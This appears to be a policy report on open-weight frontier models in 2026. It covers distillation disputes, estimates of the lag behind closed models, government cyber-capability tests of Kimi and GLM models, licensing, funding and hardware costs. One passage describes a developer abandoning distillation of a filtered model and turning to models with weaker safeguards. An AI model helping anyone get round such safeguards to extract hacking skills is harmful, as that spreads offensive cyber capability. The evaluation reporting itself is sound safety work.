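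K3's weakness at hacking is also some circumstantial evidence of distillation. British and American government institutes tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting software flaws. K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models with their safeguards switched off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and Claude's answers would therefore contain few examples to learn from. This is plausible, but K3 might be weaker at very hard tasks in general, or Moonshot might have trained it less on hacking.

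China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless in September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson said distillation is common practice and that American companies had also distilled Chinese models. Thinking Machines, for example, used Kimi K2.5 to help train Inkling. But Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use, whereas Anthropic prohibits what it says the Chinese companies did.

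American companies also defend distillation in general. In July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and more than 200 other organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter arguing mainly for open weights. They called distillation "a widely used technique" and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models was a legitimate concern, and wanted narrow legal and commercial remedies for it. Anthropic, which did not sign, agrees that distillation is a legitimate method. The dispute is mostly about whether a developer has permission, which doesn't affect how much compute distillation saves.

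### If the leading developers kept their best models back

The models that Moonshot and Z.ai publish may build partly on work that Anthropic or OpenAI paid for. Nobody outside the companies can say how much. But these models are probably cheap to train partly because their developers can query better ones, and closed developers can restrict that access.

Anthropic has not made its Mythos models available to the general public, and it reports no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Its filters on Fable seem to have had some effect too. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model because it judged their safeguards weaker. So a company that protects its model may mostly send distillers elsewhere unless its competitors do the same.

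If all the leading developers sold their best models only to vetted customers, other developers' progress would slow but not stop. They would have to learn from older or weaker models, but they could still use every open-weight model already published and distil one another's models. They could also train their own teacher models, as Moonshot did for K3. A developer that had relied on a fourfold saving would need four times as much compute to make the same progress. The saving surely doesn't apply to all of K3's estimated R&D compute, but if it did, losing it would raise the cost from $140–510 million to between $560 million and $2 billion.

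Anthropic thinks the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, compared with at least several months in May 2026, if it stopped both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. The company doesn't show how it got that range, and the estimate combines the two measures, so it is little help in estimating the effect of stopping distillation alone. Anthropic also argues that the two measures reinforce each other, because a developer needs plenty of chips to use the answers it has collected through distillation.

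Keeping a model off the market is expensive for companies that need revenue to pay for their data centres, but they can still use the model for their own research. In April, Ho thought the benefit to their research was noticeable at most, but expected it to become much larger within a few years. That benefit could then widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

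## How far behind the best closed models are the ones anyone can download?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models between four and ten months behind the best closed ones. On one popular index the lag is under two months, while forecasts of when an open-weight model will match a particular closed one reach almost a year. Researchers define "behind" differently and use different tests.

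### Looking back and looking forward

A backward-looking lag is how long before an open-weight model's release a closed model first reached the same level. Both models already exist, so calculating it only requires comparing scores and release dates. A forward-looking lag is how long an open-weight model will take to match a given closed model, which can only be forecast until one does.

The two lags are equal only if open-weight and closed models improve at the same rate. Suppose the best closed model is g points ahead on some index, closed models gain a points a year, and open-weight models gain b. Then:

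backward-looking lag = g ÷ a

forward-looking lag = g ÷ b

The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated how fast each lab's models are improving on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities: 25 points a year for Anthropic, 14.3 for OpenAI and 13.8 for Moonshot. At these rates, if Moonshot were 8 points behind Anthropic, Anthropic would have reached Moonshot's current score 3.8 months ago, but Moonshot would need 7 months to reach Anthropic's current score. If Moonshot were 8 points behind OpenAI instead, the two lags would be 6.7 and 7 months, because OpenAI and Moonshot are improving at nearly the same rate.

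For Kimi K3, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5. That is between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 5.3 and 4.4 months before K3, so its backward-looking lag was about five months. For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and put its score at about 161. Chinese models as a group were on course to reach that score in March 2027, eleven months after the announcement. Moonshot's own models were on course to reach it in late December 2026, after 8.6 months.

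These forecasts extend straight lines drawn through a handful of releases, so one unusually good model could make them wrong. But they reflect how far ahead the best closed model is, which the backward-looking lag does not. Mythos Preview had no effect on K3's five-month lag because K3 was well below it, and the lag would have been the same if Anthropic had been twice as far ahead.

### Estimates of general ability

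Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks, and it can include models that have taken only some of them. The method assumes that each model has a single level of ability, A. Each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and a slope, s, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(A − d)))

so a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch looks for the values of A, d and s that best fit all the scores together.

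In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. Its next estimate, for January to May 2026, was four months, or 8 points. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also roughly 8 points apart, but OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other, which suggests that the four-month estimate is low.

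Epoch AI's method helps explain this. For each day in the period, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score and looked for the last date when it would have matched the best closed model. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the open-weight model as matching the closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these refits.

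That rule is lenient. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The difference is small compared with the margin of error, so the rule probably counts them as equal. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The choice of index matters even more. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Short coding problems and tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) make up 58% of that index. scaling01 considers the index a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability.

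K3.1 Pro did better still in October, scoring above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). That same week, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index with Claude Opus 5.5. The two indexes measure different skills, so K3.1 Pro's lead on one doesn't mean it has caught up overall.

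### Public tests and private tests

Another way to measure the lag is to count the months between the first closed model to reach a given benchmark score and the first open-weight model to do so. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, came out in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same scores 4.3 months later. Researchers collected about 110 such intervals across 17 benchmarks. They found that in 2026 open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, which keep most or all of their questions secret.

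The most likely reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them more to public tests, either by training on similar problems or by failing to keep the test questions out of the training data. Hosting could also contribute. To stop questions from leaking, people who run private benchmarks often use outside hosts that keep no data, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should.

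The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, avoided the hosting problem when it assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own cloud servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the set-up. The gaps in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) still vary enormously from test to test:

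| Test | Access | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | Private | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% |

PortBench, a benchmark written by CAISI, tests whether a model can rebuild a program in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 36 points on PortBench but by only 6 on SWE-Bench Verified, whose problems come from public code. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

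Tuning may not explain all of this, since rebuilding a whole program is also a different kind of task from fixing a reported fault. On the science and mathematics tests, every model scores so close to the maximum that a gap could hardly show. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier.

Open-weight models lag further behind on some skills than on others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in September they were about seven months behind on Epoch's visual reasoning test, which uses photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

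Closed models that nobody outside the company can test are a further problem. Epoch's index includes only models with enough public benchmark results, and leading developers don't always release their best ones. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, according to scaling01. Anyone who counts from that day has to add six weeks to every lag behind it. (Moonshot and Z.ai presumably also use their models internally before launch, so some of this cancels out.)

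It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's average rose by a month between its two estimates, and the comparison of 17 benchmarks showed that the gap had widened since R1 came out in January 2025. But Cloutier and colleagues found open-weight developers catching up faster in each era. They argue that using one fixed set of benchmarks for all models is a mistake, because every benchmark reflects when it was made.

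### Tests of hacking ability

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in more detail for one dangerous ability, hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with older closed models on two kinds of test.

The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each of which calls for a specific skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need:

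| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

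The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to attack from beginning to end without help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier for hacking even when it was new.

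AISI estimated from these results that the lag was four to seven months. That estimate describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two, since V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on The Last Ones. AISI gives the narrow tasks more weight because it has many of them and only a few ranges. When a model stalls on a range, it is also hard to tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of what it was doing in a long task.

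The open-weight models were cheaper to run. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months, so the gap in hacking appeared to have narrowed. The institute warned against assuming this trend would continue. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and nobody knew whether open-weight models would repeat them.

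K3 did not repeat them. AISI and CAISI tested it together in July, before Moonshot published the weights, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on two tests. In ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24% but less than half the average of the best American models. Those American models achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while K3 achieved it for none.

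On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. One success shows that K3 can break into a small, weakly defended network once somebody gives it a foothold. But the range has no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers deliberately included.

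UK AISI and CAISI did not estimate a lag in months from these scores. They called the results preliminary because K3's hosting arrangements limited the tests they could run and their overall estimate of its hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone. The American models ran without their external safeguards, so their scores overstate what the public can normally get from them.

GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later and was much better at hacking. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai's own tests put it ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities, and behind only those two on ExploitBench. A developer's own scores on public tests deserve some suspicion, but a competitor was also impressed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared it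 to Mythos Preview, the first model the company had found able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic favours tighter controls on its Chinese rivals, but it had little commercial reason to praise Z.ai's model.

Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, according to its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on that index in October and matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

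The lag depends on the date it is measured from. Mantell and Stewart, writing in late October, describe the best open-weight model "today" as level with the top closed models of six to seven months before. That points to March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 eight weeks before they wrote, and its lag on that day was closer to five months. A lag measured back from the present grows by a day each day until the next good open-weight model is released.

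Moonshot's K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 represented the closed frontier of June 2026. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and had published the weights by early November, a lag of four to five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

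K3.1 Pro did this even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from its data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, this result means an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview just under seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. That is slightly earlier than the range of just over 7 to 10.6 months that scaling01 had forecast for Moonshot, though the forecast was about general ability.

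### How long it would take to train an equivalent

Even if nobody released any weights, people outside the leading companies would get more capable models over time, because better chips and methods make it cheaper to train a model of a given ability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) distinguishes two consequences. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of that ability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the richest developer, can train a better model for the same money. Large investors therefore tend to reach new abilities first and can stay ahead while older abilities spread.

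The access effect is slow for anyone with little money. If the cost of a fixed ability falls by a factor of f each year, a developer whose budget is R times smaller than the leader's has to wait

t = ln R ÷ ln f

years. Suppose the leader spends $100 million on a training run, a small group has $100,000, and the cost falls threefold a year. Then R is 1,000, and the wait is ln 1,000 ÷ ln 3, or about 6.3 years. At a rate of 2.5, the improvement in efficiency that Moonshot claims from K2 to K3, it would be 7.5 years.

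By the end of that time, the group could train a model as good as the one the leader had at the start. But the leader could still buy a thousand times as much computing power, and if it had used the same improved methods, it would be as far ahead as before.

An open release gives the group the same ability in months. Even a wait of eleven months, the longer of scaling01's two central forecasts, is about a seventh of the time the group would need to train the model itself. The group still can't train anything comparable, so in Pilz, Heim and Brown's terms it gains access without the performance effect. It also has to run the model, and one that fits on a home computer may take longer to arrive, though Epoch AI found in August 2025 that such models matched the frontier within a year.

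By the same formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget should be about 25 months behind if costs fall threefold a year, but Moonshot's and Z.ai's models are only four to ten months behind. If distillation makes training four times cheaper, the predicted lag falls to ten months, the top of that range. The calculation is crude, because budgets for a single model may differ by less than total spending does, but falling costs alone would not have kept these developers so close.

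The wait will stay short only as long as developers that can afford large training runs keep releasing the weights. If they stopped, a group with $100,000 would keep every model it had already downloaded, but would again have to wait years for anything better.

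## Who pays for free weights, and how secure is the supply?

Publishing a model's weights earns nothing directly, and it lets other companies sell the same model in competition with the one that trained it. The money for training has to come from elsewhere: largely from investors at Moonshot, from advertisers at Meta, and from online shoppers and cloud customers at Alibaba. Meta can easily afford it. According to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*, its advertising brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter, which is about $650 million a day. Even the highest estimate of Moonshot's R&D compute for K3, $510 million, is less than one day of that revenue.

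### What a company gains by publishing

A free model lowers the price rivals can charge for theirs. This suits a company that earns its money elsewhere, because its products get cheaper to run while its competitors lose income. *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that Meta and Google can subsidise their models with advertising, while other developers rely on API fees and subscriptions.

Open-weight models tend to be cheaper, but the gap depends on which models are compared. Luong found that in January 2026 Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, cost $4.81. In July the investor Tunguz put the price of the median leading open-weight model only about 15% below that of GPT-5.2, although DeepSeek's small V4 Flash was about 90% cheaper.

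But a developer can cut prices without publishing weights. Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark 1.1, and only one model of similar ability cost less to run. Publishing the weights makes a low price harder to reverse, because competing hosts can keep undercutting one another if the licence allows it, whereas Meta can raise the price of a closed model at any time.

Publishing weights also attracts developers. By March 2026 people had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, according to Luong, and some of them presumably rent Alibaba's cloud servers. Similarly, Nolan (2026) writes in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider industry even as rivals earned more from closed models.

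Recruiting is another likely motive, but the evidence for it is limited. Researchers generally like to publish their work, and DeepSeek pays less than OpenAI, so it has good reason to offer them something besides money.

The Chinese government wants open models too. In July Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai, and the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 made widespread adoption the main aim of AI policy. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half, and that Beijing subsidises users' access to models. Most of this support would help a closed model just as much, however. Luong leaves open whether Chinese companies publish their models out of conviction or because they are short of chips.

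### Moonshot's shortage of chips

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and stopped taking new consumer subscriptions on 19 July. According to the company's statement, reproduced in *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (杨, 2026), requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecasts and come close to the limit of what its chips could handle. Moonshot reserved its existing capacity for current subscribers and promised to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added capacity. It also planned to sell its coding service separately from the main Kimi subscription to match capacity to demand more closely. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) connects the pause to China's wider difficulty in getting AI chips.

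A company that is already turning customers away loses little when somebody else serves them. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that publishing lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". There is a lot more of it in the United States. Luong cites estimates that four American companies, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, spent at least $350 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2025, while China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. (Another estimate for China was $98 billion.)

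Moonshot had promised the weights when it launched K3, so the pause did not cause the release. Chan also says that the chip shortage makes publishing more attractive but does not fully explain the decision to publish. Still, if the shortage matters as much as Moonshot's experience suggests, the company would have less reason to give its models away once it had plenty of chips.

### Meta's changes of mind

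In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the essay *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. As Epoch AI summarises it, Zuckerberg argued that open models protect users' privacy, that they become safer when many people examine them, and that outside developers would improve Meta's models. He also argued that publishing the models would not undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to them was not its business.

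Meta began to retreat from open weights within a year. It was reportedly considering dropping Llama 4 Behemoth, an unfinished open-weight model, in favour of a closed one. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence. In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that the company might publish less.

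Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) treats the model as an early test of Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar spending on AI. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, five points below the two leaders, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta therefore had a competitive model to give away for the first time in a while, but it kept the weights closed. With Muse Spark 1.1, Meta also began selling access to its models through an API, which weakened the commercial argument of the 2024 essay.

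Then Meta partly reversed course again. According to Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, it launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model in early August 2026, then promised five days later to publish the weights. On the day of that promise, it also published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a laptop. Zuckerberg argued in a new essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. Nolan suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after several disappointing models, reassure investors and win political support.

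Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the larger model's weights would follow "in coming weeks". Meta released them a little over nine weeks later, on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active ones. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model extra safety training because it was releasing the weights.

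By then Meta had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta's policy now looks much like those of OpenAI and Google, which offer open-weight models but keep their best ones for their own services. Future releases may also depend on Meta's independent board, which Zuckerberg said would approve the safety criteria and check whether each release meets them.

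### Alibaba, Baidu and OpenAI

Alibaba has long published most of its Qwen models, but not some of the top ones. In 2025 it offered the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max only as a service. In April 2026, Epoch AI saw signs that the company was moving further towards closed releases.

In August, Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and said it would publish the weights the following week, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026). Fifteen weeks later it launched Qwen4-Max, which is the same size, and kept the weights closed. Alibaba presumably did publish the Qwen3.8-Max weights, because *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the closed release with the company's earlier flagships.

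Alibaba closed the model without raising the price. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens, compared with the $2 overseas customers paid for Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba says the new model beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in coding tests, as EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026) reports. If Alibaba thinks it has the best model in China, it may see less need to give it away. It has promised smaller Qwen4 models soon, and customers who start with those may later pay for the large one.

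Competition can also push a company towards openness. Baidu was committed to closed models until DeepSeek's R1 attracted wide attention in January 2025. Baidu then published ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek as a reason. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed that August. A company's past policy is therefore a poor guide to its next release. Epoch AI expects the gap between open and closed models to depend heavily on which developers choose to publish their models.

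### New American suppliers

Other American companies besides Meta are trying to compete with the Chinese releases. Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published Inkling on 15 July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters, and its Apache 2.0 licence allows almost any use. Reflection AI, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, says it wants to build open models at the frontier.

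The American start-ups Thinking Machines and Reflection each raised about $2 billion in a single round in 2025, at valuations of $12 billion and $8 billion. Moonshot raised the same amount in a round in May 2026. All three are small compared with the closed developers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2 billion on compute and infrastructure about every six weeks.

Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models, gains when open-weight models are free and plentiful, whoever makes them, because everyone who runs one needs hardware. Its revenue was more than $130 billion in the year to January 2025, nearly all from selling chips and related equipment. It also invested in Thinking Machines and Reflection. Selling hardware is probably the most durable motive for publishing, because it doesn't require the model itself ever to make money. A start-up's investors will eventually want a return,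 and Z.ai and MiniMax already have public shareholders.

### What the newer licences restrain

As open-weight models have become more valuable, some developers have attached more conditions to them. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for K2, quoted by Willison, added one requirement to a standard permissive licence. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2".

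The K3 licence keeps that rule with the new name and also requires hosts with revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI. The licence defines a host as a business that gives others access to the model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Companies that build K3 into one feature of their own product, or only pass requests to someone else's servers, are not hosts. Purely internal use is exempt from both rules, however large the company is.

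Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the $20 million revenue threshold "comically low" because it applies to almost every cloud platform that resells models. The threshold counts a company's revenue from all its products, so a host can't stay below it by selling only a little K3. Moonshot can therefore let other companies run K3 on their chips and still ask for a share of what they earn.

It may also have limited price competition. A commenter on Moonshot AI's download page complained that hosts charge about the same for K3 because they all need the company's permission. One comment is weak evidence, and similar hardware costs could also explain the similar prices.

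Customers of a host can have fewer rights than people who download the files. Databricks, an American data company that hosts Kimi models, forbids its customers from using the models or their outputs to build competing models. Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude, but the Kimi K3 licence has no such ban.

Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 sets a threshold 500 times higher. Only hosts with annual revenue above $10 billion, such as Amazon and Microsoft, have to pass a security review, IT之家 reported, but Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out. As a safety measure, the rule is easy to evade, since a malicious customer can use a small host or rent a server, but it does cover the companies that could offer the model to the most people.

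A licence works best against a company that sells openly and has money to lose. If a cloud provider's price list includes K3, Moonshot can see it and threaten to sue. It has much less chance against someone who runs a copy privately, and the files work the same for people who ignore the terms. A developer can also train a model further and rename it, which makes the original harder to recognise. Copyright may not even protect weights, because a training algorithm sets the numbers, not a person. If it doesn't, Moonshot would have to rely on contract law, which binds only people who have accepted the licence.

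Stricter terms on a new model also don't affect copies of earlier ones. People who downloaded K2 can still charge for hosting it without asking Moonshot, as long as they follow the rule about displaying the model's name.

### How many suppliers there are

By a strict count, two organisations published a frontier-class model in the year to December 2026, Moonshot and Z.ai, though the number depends on how close to the frontier a model must be. Moonshot's K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 both scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, which IT之家 described as level with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

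A looser rule, allowing a lag of about half a year, probably adds DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. The table lists one recent release from each of the five:

| Developer | Model | Weights published in 2026 | Total parameters | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | By 5 November | 2.8 trillion | Investors, subscriptions and API sales |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | August | 753 billion | Shareholders and API sales |
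| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | April | 1.6 trillion | Its founder's hedge fund, at least at first |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | August, as announced | 2.4 trillion | Online retail and cloud services |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | October | 816 billion | Advertising |

Alibaba and Meta are included partly on the basis of their own claims about these models. A looser standard could add Thinking Machines, MiniMax and Meituan, for a total of eight. OpenAI is excluded because gpt-oss is more than a year old.

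Control has partly moved from the companies that can train a frontier-class model to the even smaller group that can train one and choose to publish it. A university or start-up that wants its own frontier-class model depends on decisions at about five companies and has no say in them.

But none of the five can cut off the supply alone, because one willing publisher is enough to keep everyone supplied. Outsiders lost fairly little when Alibaba decided to close Qwen4-Max, because they had been able to download K3.1 Pro for at least eleven days. Suppose each of the five had an even chance of going closed next year, independently of the others. The chance that all five would do so is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If only Moonshot and Z.ai counted, the chance that both would close would be 1 in 4.

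They don't decide independently, though. Four of the five are Chinese, and a change of policy in Beijing could end open releases from all four at once. That would leave Meta, which has changed its mind repeatedly in little more than two years, and American start-ups that have yet to match the best Chinese models. If investors everywhere lost patience with free releases, the effect could be similar. Tighter chip controls could also delay several Chinese developers at once.

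Publishers also have less control than the claim suggests. They choose which models to release and when, and their licences give them some control over large hosts, but they can't choose who uses a released model or for what. Closed developers also have some influence over the supply, since they can make their models harder to distil.

### Released weights get old

Already downloaded models would fall behind if every developer stopped publishing weights. At the rates of improvement that scaling01 estimated for OpenAI and Anthropic, K3.1 Pro would fall another 14 to 25 points behind on Epoch AI's index within a year, roughly two to three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

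Well-funded outsiders could slow this decline by training the old weights further, as Z.ai did with its own base model to make GLM-5.3. But without new base models, improvements would probably get harder to find.

How much a model's ageing matters depends on what it is used for. A software company that needs the best coding assistant might abandon K3.1 Pro within months. Someone trying to break into poorly defended computer networks needs only a model that is good enough, and K3.1 Pro will work as well for that in 2028 as it does now, unless the networks' owners improve their defences.

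## What does it take to run a downloaded frontier model and build on it?

Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep it for good, but running it as published takes a server with eight high-end chips. The server costs more than $400,000 to buy, or roughly $60 to $140 an hour to rent. Few people would buy one for a hobby, but renting one for an afternoon costs only a few hundred dollars. Cost becomes a serious barrier for anyone who wants to run thousands of copies or train the model further.

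### How much memory K3 needs

To produce text at a useful speed, a server has to keep all of a model's weights in its chips' own fast memory. Moonshot stores most of K3's weights in a four-bit format, so each takes half a byte:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 terabytes

The files are somewhat larger, at 1.56 terabytes. The format adds a scaling factor for every group of 32 weights, which brings the total to almost 1.5 terabytes. Moonshot AI also left some parts of the network, including the attention layers that relate tokens to one another, in a more precise format that takes up more space.

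The server also needs working memory. As the model processes a text, it saves intermediate results in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This cache normally grows with the length of the text. In 69 of K3's 93 layers it stays the same size, which makes it practical to process up to a million tokens at once, but the other 24 layers still need more memory as the text gets longer.

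Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips have 1,536 gigabytes of memory in total, slightly less than the size of the model's files alone. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a free program for running models, gives 16 B200s as the minimum. The newer B300 has 288 gigabytes, so the model fits on eight of them (2,304 gigabytes), though only "barely" according to vLLM. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro, whose files are the same size, also runs on eight B300s.

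K3 can run on eight of AMD's MI355X chips instead of Nvidia hardware, and Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on two of its own systems, TechNode reports.

### What the hardware costs

Prices for a server with eight B300 GPUs vary widely. The American supplier Exxact lists one for $413,237. Nvidia's own version costs about £540,000 at the British retailer Scan (*PNY NVIDIA DGX 8x B300 2,100GB AI Server System*) and €1.16 million before tax at Servermall (*NVIDIA DGX B300*).

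Rental prices vary just as much. Thunder Compute compared public price lists in October 2026 and found B300s for between $7.10 and $17.80 per GPU-hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the going rate at $10.85 in late November. Customers who commit for longer pay less. DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)* lists a whole server from $40,228 a month, or about $6.90 per GPU-hour. Ten months' rent at that price would nearly cover the cost of buying Exxact's server.

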